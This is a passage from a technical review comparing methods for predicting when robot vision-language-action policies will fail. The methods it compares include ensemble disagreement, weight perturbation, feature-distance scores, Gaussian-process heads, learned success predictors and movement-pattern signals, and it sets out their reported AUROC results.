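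The test covered 12 LIBERO-PRO suites with 500 rollouts each. Four suites moved the objects, four changed the surroundings and four changed the objects' appearance. Perturbation had an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.814 for sampling, and was better on every suite, by between 0.010 and 0.156. Extra copies hardly explain perturbation's advantage, since a single altered copy gave an average of 0.852.

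Perturbation's advantage over sampling was less consistent once a threshold was applied. Average balanced accuracy was 0.760 for perturbation and 0.712 for sampling, but sampling did better on four of the 12 suites. The comparison also slightly favours perturbation because Lee and Har tuned its strength, whereas sampling has no equivalent setting.

Action-chunk entropy, which also comes from a single policy, was a stronger competitor, with an average AUROC of 0.843.

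| What changed | Weight perturbation | Action sampling | Action-chunk entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Surroundings | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Object appearance | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Entropy did better than perturbation on six of the 12 suites, including all three with long tasks. Much of perturbation's lead in average score comes from the object-handling suite with shifted positions, where entropy scored 0.428 and perturbation 0.640. Without that suite, the averages would be 0.886 and 0.880. Varying the weights is clearly better than varying the noise when the formula is the same, but summarizing the sampled actions differently closes most of the gap.

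Perturbation also beat sampling on the real robot with the black cup. Its AUROC was 0.862 against 0.803. Its balanced accuracy was 0.825 against 0.800, a gap equivalent to catching one more of the 20 failures. Random network distillation, which measures how unfamiliar an observation is, did better than both, with an AUROC of 0.948 and a balanced accuracy of 0.908. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliarity and failure may be more closely linked when the robot has only one task.

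### Disagreement that vanishes or follows the starting weights

Young proves that ensemble disagreement can be far too low or far too high as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Disagreement between the networks can disappear when training works too well. Suppose the training data come from many workplaces, half of which put the black cup on the left and half on the right, and nothing in the input reveals the local rule. The best prediction for a new workplace is then 50% left and 50% right. If the networks can represent this prediction and training reliably finds it, they will all make the same prediction, whatever their starting weights.

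Young demonstrated this with ensembles of eight small networks, in a version where people follow the rule 90% of the time. Knowing the rule would remove 0.368 nats of uncertainty, however long the networks train. But the ensembles' mutual information fell from 0.231 nats after ten training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. A large set of models drawn from the correct posterior would have given 0.368 nats, because half would predict left with 90% probability and half would predict right with the same probability.

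Disagreement can also come entirely from the random starting weights. For example, each member of an ensemble might be a linear policy with one weight for green cups and another for black cups. Training on demonstrations with only green cups determines the green weight but never changes the black one. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 cm, so do the members' predictions for a black cup. Raising the standard deviation of the starting weights to 10 cm raises that of the predictions to 10 cm, even though the demonstrations are identical.

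For linear models with more weights than training examples, Young proves that the ensemble's variance is

α² ‖P x‖²

where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and P x is the part of the new input x that no combination of training inputs can reproduce. The correct Bayesian variance has the same form, but with α replaced by τ, the standard deviation of the true weights that the engineer considered plausible before training. The ensemble is therefore wrong by a factor of (α / τ)². In a test with 60 weights and 20 training examples, the formula predicted the variance among 256 trained models with a median error of 1.9%.

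Young expects practical ensembles to fall between these two extremes, because training stops early and engineers tune the starting weights. Earlier work that Young cites avoids the scaling problem by drawing the starting weights from the prior and anchoring training to them.

The formula implies that, in the linear model, ensemble members fine-tuned from one pretrained policy would end up identical and never disagree, because they start with the same weights. In large networks, the order of the data evidently produces some differences, and Römer and colleagues' results show that these carry information about failure. But they are still a poor basis for treating the score as a measure of missing knowledge.

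### Why the ranking can still be useful

An alarm can work even if disagreement is on the wrong scale. In Young's linear model, doubling α quadruples the variance for every input. The order of the inputs stays the same, and a conformal threshold computed from the same ensemble also quadruples, so the same alarms go off. The variance still grows with the part of the input that the training data do not cover, which is what an engineer wants to detect. If disagreement vanishes everywhere, however, it may no longer rank the inputs.

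Keller and colleagues similarly argue that ensemble members of large policies often converge to similar behaviour, so their disagreement underestimates their uncertainty. Disagreement can still guide requests for help if it ranks situations correctly, but this isn't guaranteed. Keller and colleagues regard it as an indirect signal of demonstration coverage, because policies trained on the same data agree where demonstrations are dense.

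Disagreement helps to distinguish well-covered tasks from poorly covered ones, but it is much less helpful for distinguishing different starts of the same task. Keller and colleagues computed VFD from the first observation of each rollout, after SmolVLA had received additional demonstrations for the test tasks. Within a task, its average AUROC for failure was only 0.55. The standard starting positions differ little, and much of the variation in outcomes comes from chance during execution. In another experiment, they trained policies on all ten tasks and then altered some starts, for example by blacking out the wrist camera or rewording the instruction. VFD's AUROC within tasks was then 0.75, so disagreement was useful within a task when something visible made some attempts harder than others.

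### Errors that all members share

Disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that all ensemble members make, and members trained on the same data can easily share mistakes. For example, they can all memorise the same position of the box. Members fine-tuned from one base policy also inherit any errors from its pretraining, and members made by altering copies of a single policy start with all of its learned behaviours.

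The results on memorised positions are mixed. In the rollout where π0.5 set a bowl down at the plate's old location, the perturbation score crossed its threshold before the task failed, and its AUROC on that suite was 0.961. On the object-handling tasks with shifted positions, its AUROC was only 0.640, the lowest of all 12 suites. Small changes to the weights can reveal that a memorised movement is fragile, but some memorised movements remain stable under these changes.

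Keller and colleagues also changed the instruction partway through a rollout and tested whether VFD could distinguish the next 50 steps from the same steps of an unchanged run. The AUROC was 0.90 for a strong paraphrase, which kept the meaning, and 0.63 for an instruction negated with "do not". A harmless change of wording therefore raised disagreement much more reliably than a reversal of the command, possibly because both policies had learned to respond to the names of objects and largely ignored the negation.

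## Distance from the training data

A score that measures how much the camera image differs from those in the demonstrations could catch a failure even when the policy's actions look certain. For example, if someone moves the box and every model in an ensemble still reaches for its old position, the models agree, but the image differs from the demonstrations. The score also needs only one policy, not an ensemble.

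Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly because a slight camera movement changes almost every pixel. Engineers therefore compare features, the numbers that the policy computes internally from an observation. The full list of features for one observation is called its embedding.

### Three measures of unfamiliarity

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding z lies from the average training embedding μ:

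D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies in the training data and which features vary together. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but D² is 1.05 for the first and 20 for the second, because the features rarely move in opposite directions.

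Mahalanobis distance from a single mean can be misleading when the training data form separate groups. If half of the demonstrations have the cup at 0 cm and half at 20 cm, a cup at 10 cm has a distance of zero, although nobody demonstrated that position. Lee and Har mention an alternative, PCA-KMeans, which measures the distance to clusters of training embeddings.

Random network distillation, the method that did best on the black cup, uses two networks. The target network g has random weights that never change. Engineers train the predictor network f to reproduce g's outputs on familiar observations, and the score is the remaining error:

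s(o) = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖

The target network's outputs have no meaning, and the predictor learns to match them on inputs similar to its training data but tends to be wrong on others. For their failure detector, Römer and colleagues trained the predictor on successful rollouts and used the policy's frozen image encoder for both networks, so a small dataset was enough.

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, prove that in infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared value of this error equals the variance of an ensemble's predictions. Each trained ensemble member equals its random starting function plus a correction that makes it fit the training data. The part of the correction that comes from the training labels is the same for every member, so it does not contribute to the variance. The remaining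 terms have the same form as the distillation error. The proof assumes that the predictor, target and ensemble members share one architecture and that they do not learn new features, which holds at infinite width. Römer and colleagues' detector meets neither condition, since its predictor is larger than its target and both use learned features.

The third measure comes from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, define them by the property that the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A kernel k sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated:

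k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2ℓ²))

The bandwidth ℓ determines how quickly the correlation falls with distance. Before any observation, the function's variance is 1 everywhere. After observations at the training embeddings Z, it is

u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

where K contains the kernel values for all pairs of training embeddings and λ is a small constant for noise. The subtracted term is the information that the training data provide about the function at z.

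In a one-dimensional example, the only feature is the cup's position, with demonstrations at 0 and 10 cm, ℓ = 5 cm and λ = 0.01. For a cup at 5 cm, the kernel value with each demonstration is exp(−25/50) = 0.607. The kernel value between the two demonstrations is exp(−100/50) = 0.135. The variance at 5 cm is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.607² / (1 + 0.01 + 0.135) = 0.36.

| Cup position | 0 cm | 5 cm | 15 cm | 20 cm | 30 cm |
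|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior variance | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The cups at 5 and 15 cm are equally far from the nearest demonstration, but the variance is lower at 5 cm because there is a demonstration on each side. If the demonstrations were at 0 and 20 cm, the variance at 10 cm would be 0.96, so this measure detects the gap that the Mahalanobis distance misses.

### Kernel-variance heads

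Keller and colleagues add this variance to SmolVLA through small modules, called heads, that read the policy's embeddings without changing its actions. They rescale the embeddings using the training covariance, so the kernel uses a form of Mahalanobis distance, measured to individual training observations instead of to their mean.

One head, KV-CTX, reads the final output of the vision-language part of the policy. It averages the features for each camera and for the instruction, appends the eight numbers that describe the robot's state, and compresses the resulting 2,888 values to 512. The other head, KV-DEC, reads the action-generating part near the end of generation, always using the same starting noise.

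Setting up a head takes one pass of the training observations through the policy and one matrix factorisation, with no training and no record of which rollouts succeeded. Keller and colleagues compared the compute time, in GPU-minutes, with that of velocity-field disagreement (VFD) between two policies.

| Score | Setup and scoring per round of fine-tuning | Scoring 500 starting situations |
|---|---|---|
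| KV-CTX | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| KV-DEC | 12.0 | 8.9 |
| VFD, two policies | 43.8 | 38.8 |

The heads should save more computation with bigger policies, because the computation needed for the factorisation depends on the number of stored observations and not on the size of the policy. However, it grows with the cube of that number, and Keller and colleagues did not test more than about 10,000 observations. The heads ranked tasks by success rate about as well as VFD, but Keller and colleagues did not compare them with a plain Mahalanobis distance, so the benefit of the Gaussian process itself is unknown.

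### Finding out which input changed

Because the heads take little compute, an engineer can attach one to each input. Keller and colleagues attached a separate "raw" head to the workspace camera, the wrist camera, the instruction and the robot's state, so that each head reads its input before the policy mixes it with the others. They then altered starting observations in 17 ways, using 25 starts from each of ten simulated tasks. The AUROC values below give the probability that an altered observation scores higher than an unaltered one from the same task, so they measure how well the scores detect alterations, not failures.

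| Change | Raw workspace camera | Raw wrist camera | Raw instruction | Raw robot state | KV-DEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction strongly paraphrased | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Workspace camera moved | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Wrist image blacked out | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Target object moved 10 cm | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Reported gripper position off by 3 cm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
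| Instruction from another task | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The raw heads point to a possible source of a problem, such as a faulty wrist camera. They are selective partly by design, since a head that receives only the instruction cannot respond to a change in the image.

In the last row, the instruction names objects missing from the scene. The raw heads cannot detect this because the instruction and the scene are each familiar, and only the combination is new. "Fused" heads read the features for the same inputs after the policy has mixed them. The fused instruction head detected the mismatch with an AUROC of 0.81, and the fused state head did so with an AUROC of 0.99.

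The AUROC averaged over all 17 changes was 0.86 for KV-DEC, 0.81 for KV-CTX and 0.80 for VFD. When the target object was moved, KV-DEC scored 0.82 and VFD scored 0.69. This supports the idea that distance can reveal some changes that two policies respond to in the same way.

Keller and colleagues also changed inputs partway through rollouts, although from only two starts per task. Changing one input then affected others, because a robot that follows a different instruction soon sees different images. VFD had responded only weakly when they negated the instruction, but the raw instruction head detected the negation with an AUROC of 1.00, and KV-DEC reached 0.78. The raw head also scored 1.00 on a paraphrase with the same meaning, so it had detected the new wording rather than the reversed command.

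### Adding agreement between successive plans

A robot can also fail in a familiar scene by repeatedly changing its plan. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a Mahalanobis distance with a check on whether successive action chunks agree.

The distance uses the features just before the policy's last layer. These are computed from the same starting noise every time, so only the observation can change them. Each future step in the chunk has its own mean and covariance, and the score is the largest distance over all steps.

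The agreement check requires chunks that overlap, so it would not work for Lee and Har's robot, which carries out all 16 planned actions before replanning. If a robot carries out only 8 of the 16, the 8 unused actions cover the same moments as the start of the next chunk. The check averages the difference between the two planned gripper positions over those moments and divides it by the range of movement in the new plan. It does this because small errors matter more in slow, precise movements. A mismatch of 1 cm gives 0.5 if the plan covers 2 cm and 0.05 if it covers 20 cm. Since one change of plan is often harmless, the score is a running average in which each new value has a weight of 10%.

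VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score crosses its conformal threshold. It adds 1 to 3 milliseconds to each query, which makes queries 1.3% longer for π0.5 and 2.2% longer for X-VLA, a smaller VLA. Seligmann and colleagues tested both policies on six real-robot tasks, with about 80 rollouts each. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. The averages over the six tasks were as follows.

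| Policy | Mahalanobis distance | Plan agreement | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| X-VLA | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

By these averages, plan agreement alone did at least as well as the combination, although Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination is reliable across tasks. The distance helped on some tasks and usually gave earlier warnings. It was better at catching a policy that repeats the same movement endlessly, while plan agreement was better at catching jerky motion. Neither is likely to catch a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

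The choice of features mattered more than the choice of distance. Random network distillation had an average area of 0.73 on the last-layer features of π0.5, almost the same as the Mahalanobis distance on the same features. Its area dropped to 0.49 when the features came from random noise and all stages of generation.

### Features that merge different situations

All three measures fail if the policy gives a new situation the same features as a familiar one. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) illustrate this problem, known as feature collapse, in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They trained a network to separate two clouds of points in a plane. The network squeezed the plane almost into a line, which moved an unrelated point on top of the training data.

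Their remedy limits how much the network can shrink or stretch distances between inputs. They trained image classifiers with a Gaussian process as the last layer and tested whether its uncertainty could distinguish familiar kinds of objects from photographs of house numbers. For one such method, the AUROC was 0.498 without the limit and 0.959 with it. The two versions also used different network designs, so the limit may not explain the whole difference. Keller and colleagues did not use the limit because it would have meant retraining the policy.

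A network may not learn distinctions that its training task does not require. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Similarly, a policy trained only with empty cups may compute the same features for a full one. It would then tilt the cup as usual and spill the contents, and the distance would stay low.

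Irrelevant features can also obscure useful ones. With larger classifiers, Li and colleagues improved the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points of AUROC on average by keeping only the most informative feature directions. They needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find these directions, and those that worked best for one kind of image made detection of others worse. Irrelevant features may also be why KV-CTX, which combines the eight state values with 2,880 others, missed the 3 cm error in the reported gripper position (AUROC 0.50), although the raw state head detected it perfectly.

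### Unfamiliar but harmless changes

Policies can succeed in many unfamiliar situations, so even a perfect measure of unfamiliarity would not predict failure perfectly. Keller and colleagues compared how strongly each score responded to a change with how much that change reduced success. The rank correlation was between 0.75 and 0.79 for KV-DEC, KV-CTX and VFD, so changes that produced a stronger response usually reduced success more.

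The scores did not always match the loss of success. Mild image noise raised the wrist camera head's score (AUROC 0.82) but caused no observed drop in success. Among the changes that KV-DEC detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others caused complete failure. Some scene changes that it detected only moderately well lowered the success rate by about 40 points.

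Harmless differences from the training data cause false alarms when the threshold comes from familiar rollouts. A robot can also fail in a familiar situation, for example because the policy never learned the task well.

### Whether the score measures epistemic uncertainty

Some researchers treat distance from the training data as epistemic uncertainty. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) describes the distance between training and test features as a direct way to assess epistemic uncertainty. Keller and colleagues also use the term "epistemic uncertainty" for their heads, but only under the assumptions of their Gaussian process.

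The score can be criticized for ignoring what the policy predicts. In the chapter *Regression*, Rasmussen and Williams point out that the posterior variance depends on the training inputs and not on the observed outputs. If the embeddings are the same, ten demonstrations that all pass the bottle on the left therefore give the same variance as ten split between left and right.

An epistemic measure should leave out disagreement about the route because that disagreement is aleatoric, so this objection is not decisive. Zanger and colleagues' result also shows that the variance of an infinitely wide ensemble does not depend on the training labels.

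The choice of kernel is a more serious problem. In the one-dimensional example, raising the bandwidth from 5 to 10 cm lowers the variance at 15 cm from 0.63 to 0.16, with the same policy and demonstrations. In ordinary regression, engineers can fit the bandwidth to the observed outputs, so it reflects how quickly the right answer changes. Keller and colleagues set it from distances between embeddings alone, so the distance between two situations may be a poor guide to whether they need the same action.

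The score does work in Young's example, where the demonstrations contain only green cups. If the embeddings distinguish the colours, the variance for a black cup stays high however many green-cup demonstrations the engineer adds, but falls after the engineer adds one with a black cup. When Keller and colleagues used the heads to choose new demonstrations, all 75 requests returned a demonstration that the policy did not yet have, compared with an average of 69.3 for VFD.

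But the variance falls because the training set now contains a similar observation, whether or not the policy has learned what to do there, so "demonstration coverage" is a more accurate name. Coverage indicates epistemic uncertainty only to the extent that distances between embeddings reflect differences that matter for choosing an action. Keller and colleagues state this condition but did not enforce it in training.

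## Predicting the outcome directly

An engineer can train a separate model to predict whether a rollout will succeed. This avoids mismatches between uncertainty and failure, which occur when a robot succeeds in an unfamiliar scene, fails in a familiar one, or hesitates between two routes that both work.

### Success probability as a value function

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error from rewards. The total reward in a rollout is its return, and the value of a situation is the average return that the policy would collect from there on. Suppose the reward is 1 if the cup ends up in the box and 0 otherwise. If the policy would succeed in 60% of continuations, the value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, which is the probability of success:

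V(h) = E[Y | h] = P(Y = 1 | h)

Here h is everything observed so far, and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, use this identity to train failure predictors for VLAs. They apply the Brier score at every moment of a rollout. If the true chance of success is p, a forecast f has an expected score of

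E[(f − Y)²] = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

If a policy succeeds with probability p, a forecast f has an expected squared error of (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the forecast, so the best forecast is p. For example, when p = 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected error of 0.24, and a forecast of 0.9 has 0.33. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, p is also the policy's undiscounted value, so any method for learning values can train a failure predictor.

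The same paper gives an extreme example of harmless action uncertainty, a two-step task in which only the first action affects the outcome. An optimal policy may choose the second action at random, so its confidence is 50% even though success is certain.

### A gamble and an unknown lever

A success probability does not show where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose a machine has two levers. The first pays 0 or 10 with equal probability each time, and an engineer has watched it thousands of times. The second pays the same amount every time, but nobody has pulled it yet, and 0 and 10 seem equally likely. If a payment of 10 counts as success, the predicted chance of success is 50% for both levers.

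Distributional reinforcement learning can separate the two cases. The network predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of the average, often as a list of quantiles. In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019) use several such networks and split the variance of their predictions into an epistemic and an aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the variance between networks for each quantile, averaged over the quantiles. The aleatoric part is the variance across the quantiles after each quantile is averaged over the networks.

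With one quantile for the lower half of outcomes and one for the upper half, the levers give the following results.

| Lever | Predicted lower and upper quantiles | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | All networks: 0 and 10 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Unknown lever | Half the networks: 0 and 0; the other half: 10 and 10 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

One pull of the unknown lever would settle the disagreement, while further pulls of the gamble would change nothing.

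This split can differ from the law of total variance. Suppose one network predicts quantiles of 0 and 10, and another predicts 5 for both. Their means are equal, so the law of total variance gives an epistemic part of zero and an aleatoric part of 12.5. Clements and colleagues' formulas give 6.25 for each, and the epistemic part reflects the networks' disagreement about whether the outcome is random. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a study of power grids, measures disagreement in an equivalent way but uses the average variance within each network as the aleatoric term. Its two terms are 6.25 and 12.5, which add up to more than the total variance of 12.5, so they can't be read as shares of it.

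To save computation, Clements and colleagues estimate both parts from only two networks. The estimates are correct on average but noisy. For the unknown lever, two randomly chosen networks give an epistemic variance of 0 half the time and 50 the other half. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses larger ensembles instead.

Clements and colleagues tested their method in a small simulated grid with a cliff. The route along the ledge returned 4.8 points on average, but wind could knock the agent off. The safe route always returned 4. Agents that penalised aleatoric uncertainty learned to take the safe route. An agent that estimated this uncertainty from the spread of a single network's quantiles took longer to learn the safe route and fell more often, because the spread also included errors from lack of data.

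### Do learned returns match real ones?

The lever example assumes that the networks learn the return distributions correctly and disagree where they lack data. Later tests cast doubt on both assumptions.

In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) added four uncertainty methods to value networks for simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as training continues, but only the evidential network's did. When the researchers replaced the observations with random noise, the evidential network and a network with a Gaussian process detected the change well, while dropout and ensembles did poorly. *Ensemble-MIX* (2025) notes that in tasks with several agents, disagreement between value networks reflects both unfamiliarity with the other agents and chance in their behaviour.

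*When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) compares predicted aleatoric uncertainty with real outcomes. Prasad trained 33 agents on three small arcade games and looked for states in which the predicted distributions implied a trade-off in risk between the two best actions. For each action, Prasad restarted the game from the same state 2,000 times. These rollouts refuted 40% to 95% of the strongest predicted trade-offs, depending on the game and algorithm. The correlation between predicted and actual trade-offs was close to zero. In some Breakout states, the ball was already lost and every continuation gave the same return, but the network still predicted a wide range of returns.

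The test could detect real risk in a simulated corridor, where the agent chose at each step between a fixed reward and a coin flip with visible stakes. Prasad's method confirmed 143 of 147 predicted trade-offs, and the other four involved no real gamble. The correlation was 0.92.

In the arcade games, averaging five networks reduced false predictions but left the correlation near zero. Prasad attributes the errors to training, in which networks learn from their own changing predictions. The effect on decisions varied by game. Among the states with the strongest predictions, one algorithm's distributions identified the safer action 81% of the time in Breakout, compared with 44% for choosing the action with the higher average return. In Seaquest, the figures were 34% and 63%.

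These experiments compared the risks of two actions in games, not the chance that a robot fails, but they are a reason to test a learned spread before relying on it. Some driving systems rely on such a spread. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, uses the spread among the worst predicted returns as aleatoric uncertainty.

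### Entropy set by a training bonus

Policies trained by reinforcement learning often output action probabilities, but the entropy of those probabilities is a poor warning sign of failure. As *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020) explains, researchers often add an entropy bonus to the training objective so that the policy doesn't settle too early on a mediocre strategy. For a single decision with a bonus of weight β, the best policy chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), where Q(a) is the action's value.

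| Chance of success after going left / right | β | Probability of left / right | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 90% | 0.1 | 0.62 / 0.38 | 0.66 |
| 95% / 90% | 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 55% / 5% | 0.1 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 100% / 100% | 0.1 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0% / 0% | 0.1 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.69 |

The entropy depends on the difference between the two values and on β, which the engineer chooses. The entropy is the same whether both actions are certain to succeed or certain to fail.

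### Learning failure from a policy's features

Most VLAs learn by imitation and have no value function, but engineers can train an outcome predictor afterwards. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network on the features in a VLA's last layer, just before it outputs an action, and leaves the VLA unchanged. Each training rollout needs a label for success or failure, but not for when the failure happened. In a plot of one VLA's features, failing rollouts from different tasks ended up in the same region, which suggested that one detector could work for many tasks.

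SAFE has two versions. SAFE-MLP gives each step a score between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores, so the total can only rise. SAFE-LSTM keeps a memory of earlier steps and outputs a single score between 0 and 1. The alarm goes off when the score crosses a conformal threshold that varies over the rollout.

The researchers held out 3 of the 10 tasks in LIBERO-10 and 1 of the 4 tasks for each robot in a second simulator, SimplerEnv, and trained the detector on the rest. The table gives the AUROC on seen tasks, then on unseen tasks.

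| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | π0, LIBERO-10 | π0, SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.69 | – | – |
| Average token entropy | 0.45 / 0.50 | 0.51 / 0.59 | – | – |
| Action variance | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Cluster entropy | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.68 / 0.74 |
| Feature distance | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.90 / 0.71 |
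| SAFE-LSTM | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.93 / 0.84 | 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.89 / 0.80 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.90 / 0.85 |

The token scores were close to chance for OpenVLA, and π0 produces no tokens. On unseen tasks, SAFE-MLP had an average AUROC of 0.78 across the four settings, compared with 0.71 for action variance and 0.69 for cluster entropy. But action variance did slightly better than SAFE-MLP for π0 on LIBERO-10.

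The feature-distance score compares how far the current features are from those of past successes and past failures. It averaged 0.74 on unseen tasks, so much of SAFE's advantage over the token and action scores seems to come from using the VLA's features and labelled failures. SAFE takes less than a millisecond per query, whereas sampling ten actions makes π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

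SAFE-MLP's score keeps rising during a rollout, which raises its AUROC when failed rollouts run longer than successful ones. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compared rollouts only up to the length of the shortest one in each task. SAFE-MLP's AUROC for π0-FAST on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks was then 0.68 instead of 0.80, although the held-out tasks also differed.

### Training on the next prediction

SAFE labels every step of a failed rollout as a failure, including steps at which the task was still going well. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use temporal-difference learning instead, which trains each prediction to match the next one and only the last to match the outcome:

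loss = Σ (f(h_t) − f(h_{t+1}))² + (f(h_T) − Y)²

The sum covers all steps before the last step, T. During training, the next prediction comes from an older copy of the predictor, which is updated periodically to keep training stable.

Suppose the arm succeeds 90% of the time once it has a firm grip, and only one training rollout starts with the cup at the edge of the table. In that rollout, the arm grips the cup firmly, but the cup slips later. Training on the final label teaches the predictor that a cup at the edge means failure. Temporal-difference training also draws on the other rollouts, so the predictor learns that a cup at the edge leads to a firm grip, and that a firm grip leads to success about 90% of the time. Temporal-difference training therefore makes better use of limited data, but it also spreads errors in later predictions to earlier ones.

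The researchers compared both kinds of training on SAFE's features, using the same type of recurrent network. On unseen tasks, temporal-difference training improved the Brier score in five of six settings. The score fell from 0.172 to 0.097 for π0 on LIBERO-10, and from 0.288 to 0.215 for π0-FAST on a real robot arm. AUROC improved less consistently. It rose from 0.65 to 0.83 for π0 and from 0.57 to 0.68 on the real arm, but fell from 0.69 to 0.65 for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10.

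They also trained a predictor on OpenVLA's token probabilities alone. On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, it reached an AUROC of 0.73, while the best fixed formula applied to the same probabilities reached 0.56. Token probabilities therefore contain information about the outcome that simple averages and maximums discard, but extracting it required training on labelled failures.

### What a linear readout recognises

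Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, used a much simpler predictor. They recorded the activity in one layer of an unchanged OpenVLA model and trained a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the recorded values, to recognise the last steps before a failure. Most of the failures came from covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced the success rate from 57% to 17%.

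The AUROC was 0.972 for the best of three layers and 0.496 for the variance of OpenVLA's actions under slight image changes. Both figures come from comparing steps within failed rollouts, so they measure how well a score identifies when a rollout fails, not whether it will fail.

Mahato and Ren ask whether the readout recognises the approaching failure, the altered image or the starting position, which could be familiar because training and test rollouts began from the same positions. The rectangle was present throughout each of these rollouts, so recognising it would not by itself separate the last steps from earlier ones. Without retraining, the readout also worked to some extent on images shifted by camera jitter (AUROC 0.689), but it could be tracking image quality or progress through the task. On unaltered images, it triggered an average of 3.32 separate warnings per rollout, even though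 the researchers had set the threshold on those same rollouts.

A warning is useful only while the robot can still recover. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, restored saved simulator states from failed OpenVLA rollouts and ran the policy several times from each one to directly estimate the state's value, meaning the policy's chance of success from there. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which this estimate stays at or below 10%.

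Their predictor used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The predictor separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71 before the point of no return. Changing the predicted probability of failure that triggered an alarm had a large effect.

| Threshold | False alarms on successes | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median warning time |
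|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Of the 30 rollouts in which one of the predictor's features was most active, 29 failed. The feature was highly active when the arm was almost still near its target, so it may detect that the robot is already stuck, which is useful if the robot can still get free. Recognising the task would also have helped the predictor, because the test rollouts came from the same ten tasks as the training rollouts, and success rates ranged from 12% on one task to 80% on another.

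### Movement patterns

Some signs of trouble are visible in the commanded movements, so detecting them doesn't require access to the policy's features. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) compared three policies in simulation. VQ-BeT, which chooses movements from a learned set of discrete codes, and Diffusion Policy, which generates continuous actions, did the Push-T task. ACT, which outputs continuous action chunks, passed a cube between two robot arms. Although the title refers to vision-language-action models (VLAs), all three are small policies that take no written instructions. The AUROC for predicting failure was as follows.

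| Movement pattern | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often movement reverses direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Smoothness between successive movements | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Number of speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

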